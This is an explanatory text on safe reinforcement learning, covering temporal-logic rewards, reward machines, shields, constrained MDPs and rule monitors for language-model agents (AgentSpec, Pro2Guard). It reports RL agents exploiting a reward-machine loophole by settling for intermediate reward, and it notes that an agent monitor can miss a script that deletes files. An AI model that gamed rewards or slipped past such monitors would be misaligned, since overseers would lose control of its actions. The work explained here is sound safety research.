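*Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2019) presents a training method that converts the formula into a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton (LDBA), tracks the automaton's state alongside the environment's, and rewards the agent according to the automaton's accepting condition. The method constructs only the pairs of environment and automaton states that the agent visits, rather than the whole product.

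The difficulty is making the total reward reflect "infinitely often". *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) describes a scheme with two discount factors. In a common version, each visit to an accepting state gives a reward of r and multiplies all later rewards by 1 − r. Each visit to another state gives no reward and multiplies later rewards by 1 − r², which is much closer to 1. With r = 0.1, a run that starts in an accepting state and returns to one every second step has a total reward of 0.1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.99), or about 0.92. A run that begins with ten accepting visits and never makes another violates the formula but still has a total of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. With r = 0.01, the two totals are 0.99 and 0.10. As r approaches 0, they approach the correct values of 1 and 0.

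For any fixed r, the scheme can rank the wrong policy higher. Consider a *cautious guard* that always goes left at cell 2 and right at cells 0 and 1. It never steps towards the lava when it is next to it, and it reaches the coin only when a move from cell 1 happens to carry it two cells. It reaches the coin with probability 1, but takes 21 steps on average. The direct guard takes one step and succeeds with probability 0.9. With r = 0.1, the cautious guard earns 0.82 and the direct guard 0.89, so training favours the direct guard, even though it burns in one run out of ten. With r = 0.01, the cautious guard earns more, 0.998 compared with 0.900.

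The right setting depends on the corridor. If moves overshot once in a hundred times instead of once in ten, the discount on waiting would have to be about a hundred times closer to 1. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar but general result that no translation of "reach the goal" into discounted reward preserves the best policies, or even nearly the best, in every environment.

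A reward given only on acceptance is also *sparse*. A robot that must visit five rooms in order gets no reward until it has visited all five, and if it never does so by chance, it has no reward to learn from. The standard learner that failed on Olivieri and colleagues' harder car-park tasks had only this kind of reward.

Quint and colleagues faced the same problem, that an agent receives a penalty only after it has broken a rule. They give each monitor state q a potential, Φ(q) = (1/2)^(T(q)/B), where T(q) is the average number of steps from q to a violation and B is a baseline number of steps. When the monitor moves from q to q′, the agent receives an extra penalty proportional to γΦ(q′) − Φ(q). With B = 10 and γ = 1, this difference is 0.71 − 0.13 = 0.58 for a move from a state 30 steps away from a violation to one 5 steps away, and −0.58 for the move back. The extra penalties largely cancel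 over a run, so they guide learning without changing which policy is best. In their robot tests, this method improved the return for a given number of violations only when the penalty for violations was small.

### Reward machines

A *reward machine* is a monitor that also outputs a reward each time it moves. It has a set of states U, a starting state u₀, a rule δᵤ that gives the next state for each state and label set, and a rule δᵣ that gives the reward for each move. A reward machine for the guard could use the 27 memory states and give a reward of −1 for every action, with a further −5 whenever the latest four actions contain two reversals. This reward depends on history, but it depends only on the present once the state includes the machine's state, as *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) notes for reward machines in general. Ordinary learning algorithms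 then work unchanged.

The designer of a reward machine can also choose to reward partial progress. Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, trained agents to pick up a key and open a door in a square grid. Their machine has three states (no key, key, door open), and STL formulas trigger the transitions. On a 12 × 12 grid, agents with the machine received an average reward of 0.98 and took 27 steps, while agents with the environment's own reward received 0.20 and took 926. On a 7 × 7 grid, the two did equally well. The researchers trained only five agents of each kind per grid. The machine gave its agents both a memory and an intermediate reward, so the experiment does not show which made the difference.

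Paying for partial progress brings back the trouble with weights. In a second test, Gómez Ruiz and colleagues asked a cart with a balanced pole to visit region A on its left and then stay in region B on its right. The machine paid 1 per step at first, 2 per step after the visit to A, and 10 per step in B. Some agents settled for the 2. They stayed on the left and collected a total of about 800, where a successful agent collected about 3,000. To prevent this, the researchers described being stuck as an STL formula,

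F[100,200] G[0,300](x < 0),

which is true if the cart, from some step between 100 and 200, stays on the left for 300 steps. They ended the run whenever this happened, and all ten agents trained this way learned the full task. It is a neat repair, but somebody first had to notice the loophole and describe it.

### Robustness as a reward

STL robustness also ranks failed runs, which makes the reward less sparse. Its weakness as a reward is that the rule for "always" takes the minimum over time, so only the worst moment counts. Every guard that reaches the coin ends its run one cell from the lava, so every successful run scores exactly 0.5 on G(d ≥ 0.5), whether the guard spent the previous hundred steps in cell 2 or at the far wall.

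A common remedy is to replace the minimum of x₁, …, xₙ with a smooth version, such as

−(1/k) · log(e^(−kx₁) + … + e^(−kxₙ)),

in which low values count most but all of them count. The guard's walk to the far wall and back had margins of 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5. With k = 5 the smooth minimum is 0.497, almost the true 0.5, but the other five moments have hardly any influence. With k = 1 they have about half of it, and the score falls to −0.22, which marks a safe walk as a violation. Researchers are still looking for a better compromise, as in *SparseMax-dSTL* (2026).

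Robustness also depends on history, since the lowest margin may lie far in the past. For a plain "always" rule, the learner can store the lowest margin so far. For a rule such as "after every visit to the target, return to the centre within 30 steps", it may also have to track several deadlines at once. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) uses a reward machine that keeps a list of clocks and starts a new one when a new deadline begins.

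They tested the method on a cart with a pole and four simulated robot arms and hands. The task was to move a measured position above 3 and then below −3 without ever leaving the range from −6 to 6. A harder version added the rule about returning to the centre within 30 steps. The agents used for comparison trained on robustness and had either a record of the last 5, 50 or 500 positions or a neural network with its own memory. On the easier version, the agents with the machine soon satisfied the formula in every run, and did better than the others in four of the five environments. With the deadline added, the agents trained on robustness got much worse, even with a complete record of the run, whereas those with the machine, whose memory is designed around the formula, still satisfied it in all or nearly all runs.

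Bozkurt and colleagues also prove that a policy with the highest possible return, 1, satisfies its formula with probability 1. But a return of 1 requires full reward from the first step, so no policy can achieve it on a task that takes time to complete. The list also has a fixed length, 50 entries in the experiments, and when it is full, the machine treats any further deadline as missed.

### Large monitors and wrong labels

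The reversal monitor needs 27 memory states because its window covers four actions. If the designer simply stores the past actions, a window of 11 needs 3¹⁰ = 59,049 memory states, and the product can have up to 295,245 states. Merging states reduces these numbers, but combining rules multiplies them, so a monitor with 27 states and another with 20 can produce 540 combinations. In the worst case, the size of an LDBA grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

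Some requirements need more memory than any finite monitor has. For example, "Do errand a some number of times, then errand b equally often" requires a count that can grow without limit. Brozovich, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives*, found that even with the count capped at 15, the automaton for this task had 137 states. Instead of using the automaton, they trained a neural network to predict, from the run so far, whether the agent would go on to satisfy the specification, and gave the agent the network's internal features in place of the monitor's state.

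On the counting task in a small grid, four of five agents learned to do each errand nine times, and the fifth never got beyond once. Agents trained with the capped automaton reached two. On a four-legged robot with an ordinary LTL task, the new method earned an average reward of 0.091, against 0.072 and 0.057 for two methods that had the exact automaton, though it learned more slowly. Brozovich and colleagues could read the correct automaton state from the network's features 99.6% of the time on the robot task and 94% of the time on the counting task. That is accurate enough to learn from, but an exact monitor always tracks the state correctly. Their method avoids the need for an exact monitor, but it still needs a program that decides whether each finished run met the specification.

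An exact monitor is only as reliable as its labels. Suppose a camera reports lava by mistake at 1% of steps. The lava monitor never leaves "violated", so the probability that it wrongly reports a violation within 50 steps is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, even if the guard never touches lava. The version of the reversal monitor that stores three actions recovers from a misread action after three more steps. A designer who expects noisy labels therefore has some reason to prefer rules that depend only on a short window of steps, even if they require more states.

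### Guarantees from finitely many samples

Even with a perfect monitor, a learner still has to discover how the environment behaves. For ordinary discounted reward, some algorithms are *probably approximately correct* (PAC). For any tolerance ε and failure probability δ, they find a policy within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ, using a number of samples they can fix in advance. That number may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the environment's unknown probabilities.

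*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proved that an LTL formula allows such a guarantee exactly when it can always be decided within some fixed number of steps. "Reach the coin within two steps" meets this condition, but "eventually reach the coin" and "never enter the lava" do not.

Their argument uses two environments. In each, the agent starts in a state with two actions. One action leads to a good state with a small probability p, the other leads to a bad state with the same probability, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. The only difference between the environments is which action is which. Until the agent has left the starting state at least once, it can only guess which environment it is in. If it guesses wrong and repeats the bad action forever, it will reach the bad state with probability 1. To be wrong with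 probability at most δ, the agent needs at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p) samples. For δ = 0.1, this is 16 samples if p = 0.1, about 1,600 if p = 0.001 and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since p is unknown and can be arbitrarily small, no number of samples fixed in advance is enough.

Yang and colleagues also ran several published algorithms on this example, with p between 0.1 and 0.001, and the number of samples the algorithms needed rose steeply as p fell. However, the theorem is about the worst-case environment, and a rule about the guard's own actions avoids this problem. The guard can obey the reversal rule without knowing anything about the corridor, for example by never going left.

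The simplest way to avoid the theorem is to set a time limit. If every match in a game ends after at most 10,000 steps, any formula can be decided within 10,000 steps, and a PAC guarantee exists. The guarantee may have little practical use, because the number of samples it requires can grow with the length of the match.

Discounting works for a similar reason, as rewards beyond some horizon hardly matter. In 2023, Yang and colleagues proved that an objective has a PAC algorithm if a computer can approximate it to any desired accuracy from a finite part of the trace. That covers reward machines with discounting and the scheme with two discount factors. But the guarantee then applies to the discounted objective, so in the corridor with r = 0.1, a PAC algorithm would reliably find the direct guard, which is the wrong one.

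It also helps to have a lower bound on the smallest non-zero transition probability, because the bound determines how long the learner must try an action before it can rule out a rare effect. A games studio often has this number because its own programmers wrote the environment, whereas nobody has it for a robot outdoors.

Palasamudram and colleagues do not require a known lower bound on the transition probabilities, and accept a guarantee that holds only in the limit. Their algorithm handles the task of reaching a goal. Any LTL formula reduces to this task, with the goal being the set of pairs in the product MDP from which the agent can satisfy the formula with probability 1. At stage k, the algorithm assumes that no transition has a probability below 1/2ᵏ and aims for a policy within 1/2ᵏ of the best, with a failure probability of at most 1/2ᵏ. The assumption eventually becomes true. From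 then on, the failure probabilities add up to a finite number, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail. Since there are only finitely many memoryless deterministic policies, one that is close enough to the best must itself be optimal.

In the corridor the smallest probability is 0.1, so the assumption holds from stage 4, where 1/2⁴ is about 0.06. Stage 4 is also precise enough to separate the best policy, the cautious guard, which always reaches the coin, from the runner-up, which succeeds with probability 0.9. Someone who didn't know the corridor couldn't tell that stage 4 is enough. The general lower bound that Palasamudram and colleagues prove for the gap between two policies is about 10⁻⁴² here, and the algorithm would reach that precision only at stage 140.

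The algorithm did much better in practice than the bound suggests. The researchers ran a version with some practical adjustments ten times on each of nine standard benchmarks, and the learned policy's success rate typically settled by stage 2. On one benchmark, a classic puzzle about processes that share resources, the algorithm's upper and lower estimates of the success probability began to converge only around stage 16. So for most of the training, users had no way to know that the agent already had a policy as good as any it would find.

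## Blocking unsafe actions with a shield

An engineer computes a shield from the specification and a model of the environment before training starts. The shield then blocks or replaces every action that could lead to a violation, so the learner doesn't fall into the lava even once. The learning algorithm doesn't need to change.

### Shield synthesis as a game

Alshiekh and colleagues compute a shield by solving a game. The agent chooses an action, and an opponent chooses any result the model permits. The agent loses if the run ever violates the specification. The game does not use probabilities, so an overshoot that happens once in ten moves counts the same as one that happens once in a million.

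The computation has four steps:

1. Pair the model's states with the monitor's states, as in the product MDP, and mark as lost every pair in which the monitor reports a violation.
2. Mark a pair as lost if every action there has at least one possible result that is already lost.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new. The pairs that remain form the *winning region*.
4. In each remaining pair, allow exactly those actions whose possible results all lie in the winning region.

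In the corridor, step 1 marks cell 4. Step 2 marks no other cells, since a guard at cell 2 can still stay or go left. The winning region is cells 0 to 3, and the only action that can take the guard out of it is "right" at cell 2. The shield forbids that action and allows all others.

In other environments, the shield must also forbid actions that could lead to a cell where no action is safe. Suppose cell 2 held a conveyor belt that carried the guard right whatever it chose, usually one cell and sometimes two. Every action at cell 2 could then end in lava, so step 2 marks cell 2 as lost. A right move from cell 1 usually lands on the belt, and a right move from cell 0 lands there if it overshoots, so the shield forbids both. The guard survives in cells 0 and 1 but never gets the coin, and no shield can protect it if it starts at cell 2.

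Alshiekh and colleagues give an example in which the shield must look further ahead. A water tank holds up to 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. When the valve is open, one to two litres flow in per second, and up to one litre per second flows out at any time. The valve must also keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add six litres, and the labels count 99 as the highest safe level. This limit comes from solving a game with 602 states and does not appear in the specification.

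Alshiekh and colleagues prove that no run under the shield violates the specification, whatever the learner does. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some environment that fits the model could then cause a violation no matter what the agent did next. Both proofs assume that the model includes everything the real environment can do. The model may also include things the real environment can't do, and it may leave out details that don't affect safety. But if the environment does something outside the model, the guarantee no longer holds. For example, if the model of the corridor left out the overshoot, the shield would let the guard go right at cell 2.

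### Offering safe actions or correcting a choice

A *pre-shield* gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from. A *post-shield* lets the learner choose any action and replaces the choice if it is unsafe. At cell 2, a pre-shield gives the guard the options "left" and "stay", whereas a post-shield lets the guard pick "right" and then replaces it with a safe action such as "left".

Pre-shields need a learning algorithm that can handle a changing list of actions. Post-shields work with any algorithm, and even with a policy that has finished training, but the engineer has to decide how the learner scores an action that the shield replaced. The learner can record a penalty for the action it proposed, or credit that action with the reward the replacement earned. With the second option, the guard may well learn that "right" is an excellent choice at cell 2, because the shield turned it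 into "left" every time. If someone then removes the shield, the guard will burn in one run out of ten. Penalties make this less likely but don't rule it out, so the shield has to stay on after training.

The learner can also submit a ranking of several actions, and the shield executes the first safe one. This speeds up learning because the learner gets information about several actions from one step.

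### The first experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues took the idea of a shield from work on reactive systems, such as hardware controllers, and tested it on learners in four settings. In a 9 × 9 grid, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting walls or staying on a bomb for more than two steps. In a 15 × 9 grid, it had to avoid a moving opponent. The shield took 2 seconds to compute for the smaller grid and 0.6 seconds for the larger one. Only unshielded robots received negative rewards, and shielded robots tended to learn faster. An unshielded robot with a large penalty for unsafe actions never reached the best score in the smaller grid. In the larger grid, only the robot that ranked three actions and was not penalised when the shield corrected it found the best path.

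A simulated car learning to drive around a block never crashed with a shield, but without one it was still crashing at the end of training. The shield used only coarse input about which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. In the water tank experiment, agents found the best policy with or without a shield, but the shielded agents found it much sooner.

The fourth setting was *Seaquest*, an Atari game about a submarine that rescues divers. One rule required the submarine to surface before its oxygen ran out. Another, which is more about sensible play than safety, forbade it to surface with plenty of oxygen and no divers on board. The shield enforced both rules, and the score stayed about the same. However, the shield read the oxygen level and depth directly from the simulator, while the agent saw only the screen. The grids were also easy to shield because the researchers had exact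 models of them. The experiments show that a shield can help a learner when a good model is easy to get, but they don't show how often that is the case.

### What zero risk costs the guard

With "right" forbidden at cell 2, the best the guard can do is to behave like the cautious guard of the previous section, which goes left at cell 2 and right at cells 0 and 1. Its average of about 21 actions follows from three equations. Let T₀, T₁ and T₂ be the average number of actions it still needs from cells 0, 1 and 2. Each is one action plus the average of what follows:

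T₂ = 1 + 0.9 T₁ + 0.1 T₀

T₁ = 1 + 0.9 T₂

T₀ = 1 + 0.9 T₁ + 0.1 T₂

The second equation has no further term because the remaining 0.1 is the probability of overshooting onto the coin. Subtracting the third equation from the first gives T₂ − T₀ = 0.1(T₀ − T₂), so T₀ = T₂. The first equation then becomes 0.9 T₂ = 1 + 0.9 T₁, and substituting this into the second gives T₁ = 2 + 0.9 T₁. Hence T₁ = 20 and T₂ = 190/9, or about 21.1.

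The shielded guard paces between cells 1 and 2, occasionally visiting cell 0, until a slip carries it to the coin. It takes 21 times as long as the direct guard to get there, but it removes a one-in-ten risk. A later section discusses how odd this pacing looks.

People often complain that shields make agents too cautious. In this example, the caution comes from the requirement. Any shield that lets the guard go right at cell 2 will sometimes let it burn, so a designer who finds the pacing absurd did not mean "never" when writing the requirement. The complaint is more justified when the model is too pessimistic. Suppose the engineer is unsure how far the guard can slip and writes three cells into the model to be safe. According to the model, a right move from cell 1 could then reach the lava, so the shield forbids that too. The guard can then never get the coin, even though slips in the real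 corridor never exceed two cells.

### Shields that tolerate some risk

A *probabilistic shield* allows an action if its risk is low enough. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of action a in state s as

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′),

where the sum runs over all next states s′, and V(s′) is the lowest probability of a violation that any policy can achieve from s′. In the corridor, V is 1 in the lava and 0 everywhere else, since a guard outside the lava can always pace. "Right" at cell 2 therefore has a risk of 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and every other action has a risk of 0. A shield with a threshold of 0.1 allows the direct move, and one with a threshold of 0.05 sends the guard back to pacing. If every action in some state exceeds the threshold, the shield allows the least risky ones.

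A fixed threshold is awkward in environments where some danger is unavoidable. In *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020) instead compare each action with the safest one available and block it if it is riskier by more than a set margin. For our guard, the margin has to be a difference rather than a ratio, because the safest action at cell 2 has a risk of 0, so a risk of 0.1 would exceed any ratio limit.

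### Risk over a whole run

Limiting the risk of each action does not limit the risk of a whole run. If the guard must cross five corridors like this one, a shield with a threshold of 0.1 allows the direct move in each, and a guard that takes it every time burns with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41. The formula for risk leaves out this accumulation because V is calculated as if the guard will behave as safely as possible from the next step on.

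One remedy is for the shield to keep a running total of the risk taken. If the designer allows a risk of 0.2 for all five corridors, the first direct move uses up 0.1. The second uses 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, because the guard has a 0.9 chance of surviving the first. The third would add 0.081 and bring the total to 0.271, so the shield blocks it and the guard paces from there on. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, call this an *optimistic* shield. It works here because the direct guard has only one way to survive each corridor.

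The tally can fail when there are several branches. Suppose chance sends the agent into one of two rooms with equal probability. Each room has a harmless door and a deadly one, and the designer allows a total risk of 0.5. A policy that takes the deadly door in only one of the rooms is acceptable, but a policy that takes the deadly door in both rooms is not. The shield can only observe the room the agent enters. If it blocks the deadly door there, it may interfere with an acceptable policy, but if it allows that door in both rooms, it lets the unacceptable policy through.

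Heck and colleagues turn this example into a proof that, for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment where no shield can both enforce the limit and allow every acceptable policy. At a limit of exactly 0, the absolute shield does both, which is why the problem did not appear in the original work. They also describe a *pessimistic* shield, which assumes that the agent would take every risk on the branches it did not visit. This shield enforces the limit, but in their tests it was as strict as the absolute shield.

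Their better solution starts with the absolute shield and relaxes it after each run. It permits each risky choice that the agent proposed, from the next run on, if the worst policy the shield would then allow still meets the limit. Permitting the choice immediately would break the guarantee, because the shield could allow the deadly door in whichever room the agent entered, and over many runs the agent would enter both.

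In one test, on a slippery 5 × 3 grid with a pit, a greedy agent without a shield fell into the pit 12.5% of the time. With a risk limit of 10%, the absolute shield and a shield that limited the extra risk of each step both allowed only 2% of the agent's choices. The new shield allowed 20% and kept the total risk at 10%. In a second test, about managing a device's power, the greedy agent had a 47.9% chance of violating the specification. The per-step shield blocked nothing, even with a limit of 1%, whereas the new shield met a limit of 5% and still allowed 84% of the agent's choices. For an agent that moved at random through a drone-delivery task, the new shield allowed hardly more choices than the absolute shield, presumably because such an agent seldom repeats itself.

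*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) avoids the two-room problem by requiring the agent to specify, at each step, how to divide its remaining *violation budget* among the possible next states. An agent with a budget of 0.5 can reserve 1 for the left room and 0 for the right, an average of 0.5, and may then take the deadly door on the left. It can't reserve 1 for both rooms. Heck and colleagues' theorem does not apply because the shield now has information about the branch the agent will not visit.

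A budget also gives our guard an option between pacing and gambling. With a budget of 0.05 at cell 2, it can toss a coin and go right on heads, which uses the whole budget (0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05). On tails it has no budget left and must pace. Averaged over both outcomes, it needs 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 21.1, or about 11, actions.

### Where the model comes from

All these shields need a model of what actions can lead to. Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024), in *Safety Through Permissibility*, object that writing a model takes a lot of human effort, that learning one slows training, and that computing a shield in advance takes time exponential in the number of state and action dimensions. They propose instead that the designer list and block actions that are unsafe or can never be part of the best policy. The list doesn't have to be complete, since the agent can learn the rest.

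That is much less work when the list is obvious. But Alshiekh and colleagues had already argued that some model is unavoidable if the safe actions depend on the state, and writing a list of forbidden actions also requires knowledge of the environment. Someone has to know about the overshoot to put "right at cell 2" on the list. Politowicz and colleagues also restrict their analysis to deterministic environments and assume that an unsafe action always brings the lowest reward and ends the episode, but in the corridor the unsafe action has the highest expected return.

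The objection hardly matters for some specifications. A shield for the reversal rule, for example, needs only the monitor, because the rule concerns the guard's own actions and "stay" never breaks it.

The amount of computation done in advance is easier to reduce. Könighofer and colleagues observe that many agents make real decisions only occasionally. A robot in a factory corridor has nothing to decide until it reaches the next junction, and a computer can use that time to analyse the choices it will have there. Their shield analyses only the situations that the agent could reach next, and looks a limited number of steps ahead from each. They tested it on a two-player version of *Snake* and found that it could keep up with the game. Giacobbe and colleagues' shield for Atari games, described two sections below, also looks a limited number of steps ahead.

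If nobody knows the probabilities, the engineer can estimate them from samples, but a plain estimate is dangerous. In 20 trials of "right" at cell 2, there is a 12% chance that the guard never overshoots. In that case the estimated risk would be 0, and the shield would allow the move. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead compute an interval for each probability and build the shield for the worst values in those intervals. After 20 trials without an overshoot, the upper end of a 95% interval is about 0.17. It is 0.18 after 100 trials with 10 overshoots, and 0.12 after 1,000 trials with 100 overshoots. If the designer tolerates a risk of 0.15, the shield allows "right" after 1,000 trials but not after 100.

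The experiments used two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs and *Pacman*, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action and an overall confidence of 95%. Shields built on plain estimates often broke the limit when the number of samples was small or moderate. The interval shields kept to it throughout, but their return was lower until the number of samples increased. In one *Pacman* version, small samples gave intervals so wide that no shield could meet the limit. The samples came from a simulator, where nothing protected the agent during collection. An outdoor robot would need some other safe source of data.

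Delayed observations also make a shield more cautious. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, develops shields that remain correct under such delays, and tests shields in driving simulators. If our guard learns its position one step late and has just gone right from cell 0, it may be in cell 1 or cell 2. A zero-risk shield must then forbid another right move until the guard has waited to learn which cell it is in. Cano Córdoba also applies shields beyond physical safety, to keep a series of decisions fair between groups of people.

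### Continuous movement and deadlines

A robot's position varies continuously, so the steps of the five-cell game don't apply directly. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) use data to estimate a region in which the agent can probably keep itself safe, and lay a fine grid over it to make the computation finite. They used a version of *Mountain Car*, in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The car had to stay within a given range of positions and speeds.

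Of 30 training runs without a shield, 9 were safe throughout. With the shield, all 30 were safe for both learning algorithms tested. The shield raised the number of runs that reached the goal from 23 to 28 with DQN, which uses a neural network, but lowered it from 23 to 20 with SARSA, a simpler method. Hashimoto and colleagues attribute the drop to the shield being conservative, since the car needs to build up speed near the edge of the safe region. The method also needs an initial region already known to be safe, and its formal guarantee doesn't fully cover a shield that the engineer keeps updating from the same data.

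*Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2026) presents a shield that enforces deadlines as well as prohibitions. The paper uses signal temporal logic to specify that a robot must watch over an area and visit a moving charging station in time. The shield relies on a *control barrier function*, a quantity that must not fall below zero, which here measures the time to spare. Suppose the robot is 30 metres from the charger with 40 seconds left. The charger moves at up to 0.5 metres per second, and the robot at up to 2, though wind may slow it to 1.5. In the worst case, the robot must cover 30 + 0.5 × 40 = 50 metres at 1.5 metres per second, which takes 33.3 seconds and leaves 6.7 to spare. If the learner's action would use up this margin too fast, the shield adds the smallest correction that prevents it.

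With two moving chargers and a visit required in every window of 90 steps, the robot met the specification in 99.56% of training episodes. In a harder task that added timed visits to two randomly moving targets, it did so in 95.2%. In most failures it arrived slightly late, and Yüksel and colleagues prove a bound on the delay. In both tasks, the robot earned less reward than an unconstrained one because it had to keep leaving the area it was watching. The mathematics applies to a robot that can immediately move in any direction, so a car would need a more conservative version.

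### TempestPy

Shields are still rare in ordinary reinforcement learning, partly because the software has been hard to use. Pranger and Könighofer's *TempestPy* is a Python library that connects a program for computing shields with Gymnasium, the standard interface between learning algorithms and environments. The user supplies a model, a property and a risk threshold, and the library wraps the environment in a pre-shield or a post-shield. The library can generate the model automatically for the *MiniGridSafe* grid worlds, but users must still supply one for other environments, which is the main obstacle to using shields.

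Pranger and Könighofer tested shielding on a grid with lava and slippery tiles, where the agent slipped sideways with probability 0.1. With shield thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the agent earned high reward early in training and rarely fell into the lava. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. In a second grid, an adversary patrolled a fixed route, though the shield was built on the assumption that it could move in any way. The shielded agent soon reached the goal reliably, while the unshielded one never learned to avoid the adversary. These results are averages over five training runs.

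The thresholds apply to single actions, so Heck and colleagues' warning holds here too. A threshold of 0.01 does not mean that the agent falls in at most one run in a hundred. The library also lists every state of the model separately, which currently limits it to small environments. It would handle the corridor quickly, but probably not a full 3D game unless somebody first reduced the game to the few facts that the rule depends on.

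### Rules for language-model agents

Similar checks now apply to language-model agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools such as a browser or a command line. AgentSpec (2025) is a small language in which a developer writes rules, each with a triggering event, a condition and a response, such as stopping the agent or asking the user. A program evaluates the rules before the next action takes effect. A typical temporal rule is "Send no file until the user has approved", or (¬send U approve) ∨ G ¬send. Enforcing it takes only a small monitor and no game, because the agent can always refrain from sending. Rules about consequences require some prediction. Pro2Guard (2025), a successor to AgentSpec, estimates from recorded runs how likely the agent is to reach an unsafe state, and intervenes when that probability exceeds a threshold. The labels are much harder to get right than in a corridor.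 A program can easily recognise a request to send a file, but it may not recognise that a long script deletes one, in which case the rule against deleting files is not triggered.

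## Limiting how often something happens: from safety costs to natural movement

A shield suits rules that the agent must never break, or may break only with a small probability. Other requirements limit how often something happens. For example, a game character may be allowed to look away from its target at most a tenth of the time, and a delivery robot to brush against a wall at most once a week. *Constrained reinforcement learning* gives the learner these limits as numbers, alongside the reward. It needs no model of the environment, because the learner estimates from its own runs how often each event happens. But the learner has to break the limits to learn about them, so the method alone offers no protection during training.

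### Constrained MDPs

A *constrained MDP* (CMDP) is an MDP with cost functions C₁, …, C_K and a limit dₖ for each. A cost function gives every state and action a number, as the reward does, and Jₖ(π) is the expected sum of cost Cₖ over a run. The problem is to

maximise J(π) subject to Jₖ(π) ≤ dₖ for every k.

The guard's reward is −1 per action, as before, and its cost is 1 for landing in the lava and 0 otherwise. The expected cost is then the probability of burning, so a limit of 0.05 allows the guard to burn in at most 5% of runs. The direct guard, which always goes right, takes one action but burns in 10% of runs, so it breaks the limit. The cautious guard, which paces until a slip carries it to the coin, never burns and so stays well below the limit, but it takes 21.1 actions on average.

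### Why no single penalty gives a 5% rate

A designer without a CMDP would subtract a penalty w for lava and look for the value of w that gives a 5% rate. The direct guard then loses 1 + 0.1w on average, while the cautious guard loses 21.1 whatever w is. The two losses are equal at w = 201.1.

| Penalty w | Loss of direct guard | Loss of cautious guard | Better guard | Lava rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
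| 50 | 6.0 | 21.1 | direct | 10% |
| 200 | 21.0 | 21.1 | direct | 10% |
| 202 | 21.2 | 21.1 | cautious | 0% |
| 1,000 | 101.0 | 21.1 | cautious | 0% |

The lava rate jumps straight from 10% to 0%. At exactly 201.1, the two guards and all their mixtures lose the same amount, so the agent does no better with the mixture that burns 5% of the time than with any other.

That mixture is the guard from the previous section with a risk budget of 0.05. It tosses a fair coin before each run, acts as the direct guard on heads and the cautious guard on tails, and takes about 11.1 actions on average.

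The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains why this happens. An ordinary MDP always has a best policy that never randomises, and adding a penalty to the reward still gives an ordinary MDP. In a CMDP, the best policy may have to randomise, so even the right penalty can lead the learner to a wrong policy. The post compares this to rock-paper-scissors, where every strategy wins equally often against an opponent who plays at random, but only random play leaves the opponent nothing to exploit.

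The post also notes that it can be hard to get people to accept randomisation. A company may not want to explain that what a customer saw was chosen at random. Game designers have less reason to object to it, since they often want variety anyway.

### The limit holds on average

The guard that tosses a coin before each run takes a 10% risk in half its runs and no risk in the rest, so its 5% risk is an average across runs. Seeing the guard burn twice in a row doesn't show a player that it broke the limit.

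Policies that meet the same limit can also look quite different. Expected reward and costs depend only on how often, on average, a policy takes each action in each state, and a memoryless policy can always match those frequencies. On average, the coin-tossing guard visits cell 2 about 5.55 times per run and moves right from it 0.5 times. A memoryless guard that moves right with probability 0.5/5.55, or about 0.09, on every visit to cell 2 therefore also burns in 5% of runs and takes 11.1 actions on average.

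The first guard walks straight towards the coin in half its runs. The second does so in only 9%, and usually paces for a while before it takes the risk. Both behaviours are optimal solutions of the same CMDP, so a designer who prefers one has to add another requirement.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

The usual way to solve a CMDP is the *Lagrangian method*, which replaces each fixed penalty with a *multiplier* λₖ ≥ 0 that changes during training. With one limit, the Lagrangian is

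L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J₁(π) − d₁).

Suppose the learner chooses π to make L large, and an opponent then chooses λ to make it small. If the policy breaks the limit, the bracket is positive, and the opponent can push L as low as it likes by raising λ. If the policy meets the limit, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves L = J(π). The learner's best choice is therefore the policy with the highest return among those that meet the limit, which solves the original problem.

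In practice, an algorithm alternates between two updates. It improves the policy for the reward R − λC₁, using any ordinary learning method, and then it changes the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J₁(π) − d₁)),

where η is a step size. The multiplier rises while the agent breaks the limit and falls while the agent has room to spare. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it a "learned price of constraint violation".

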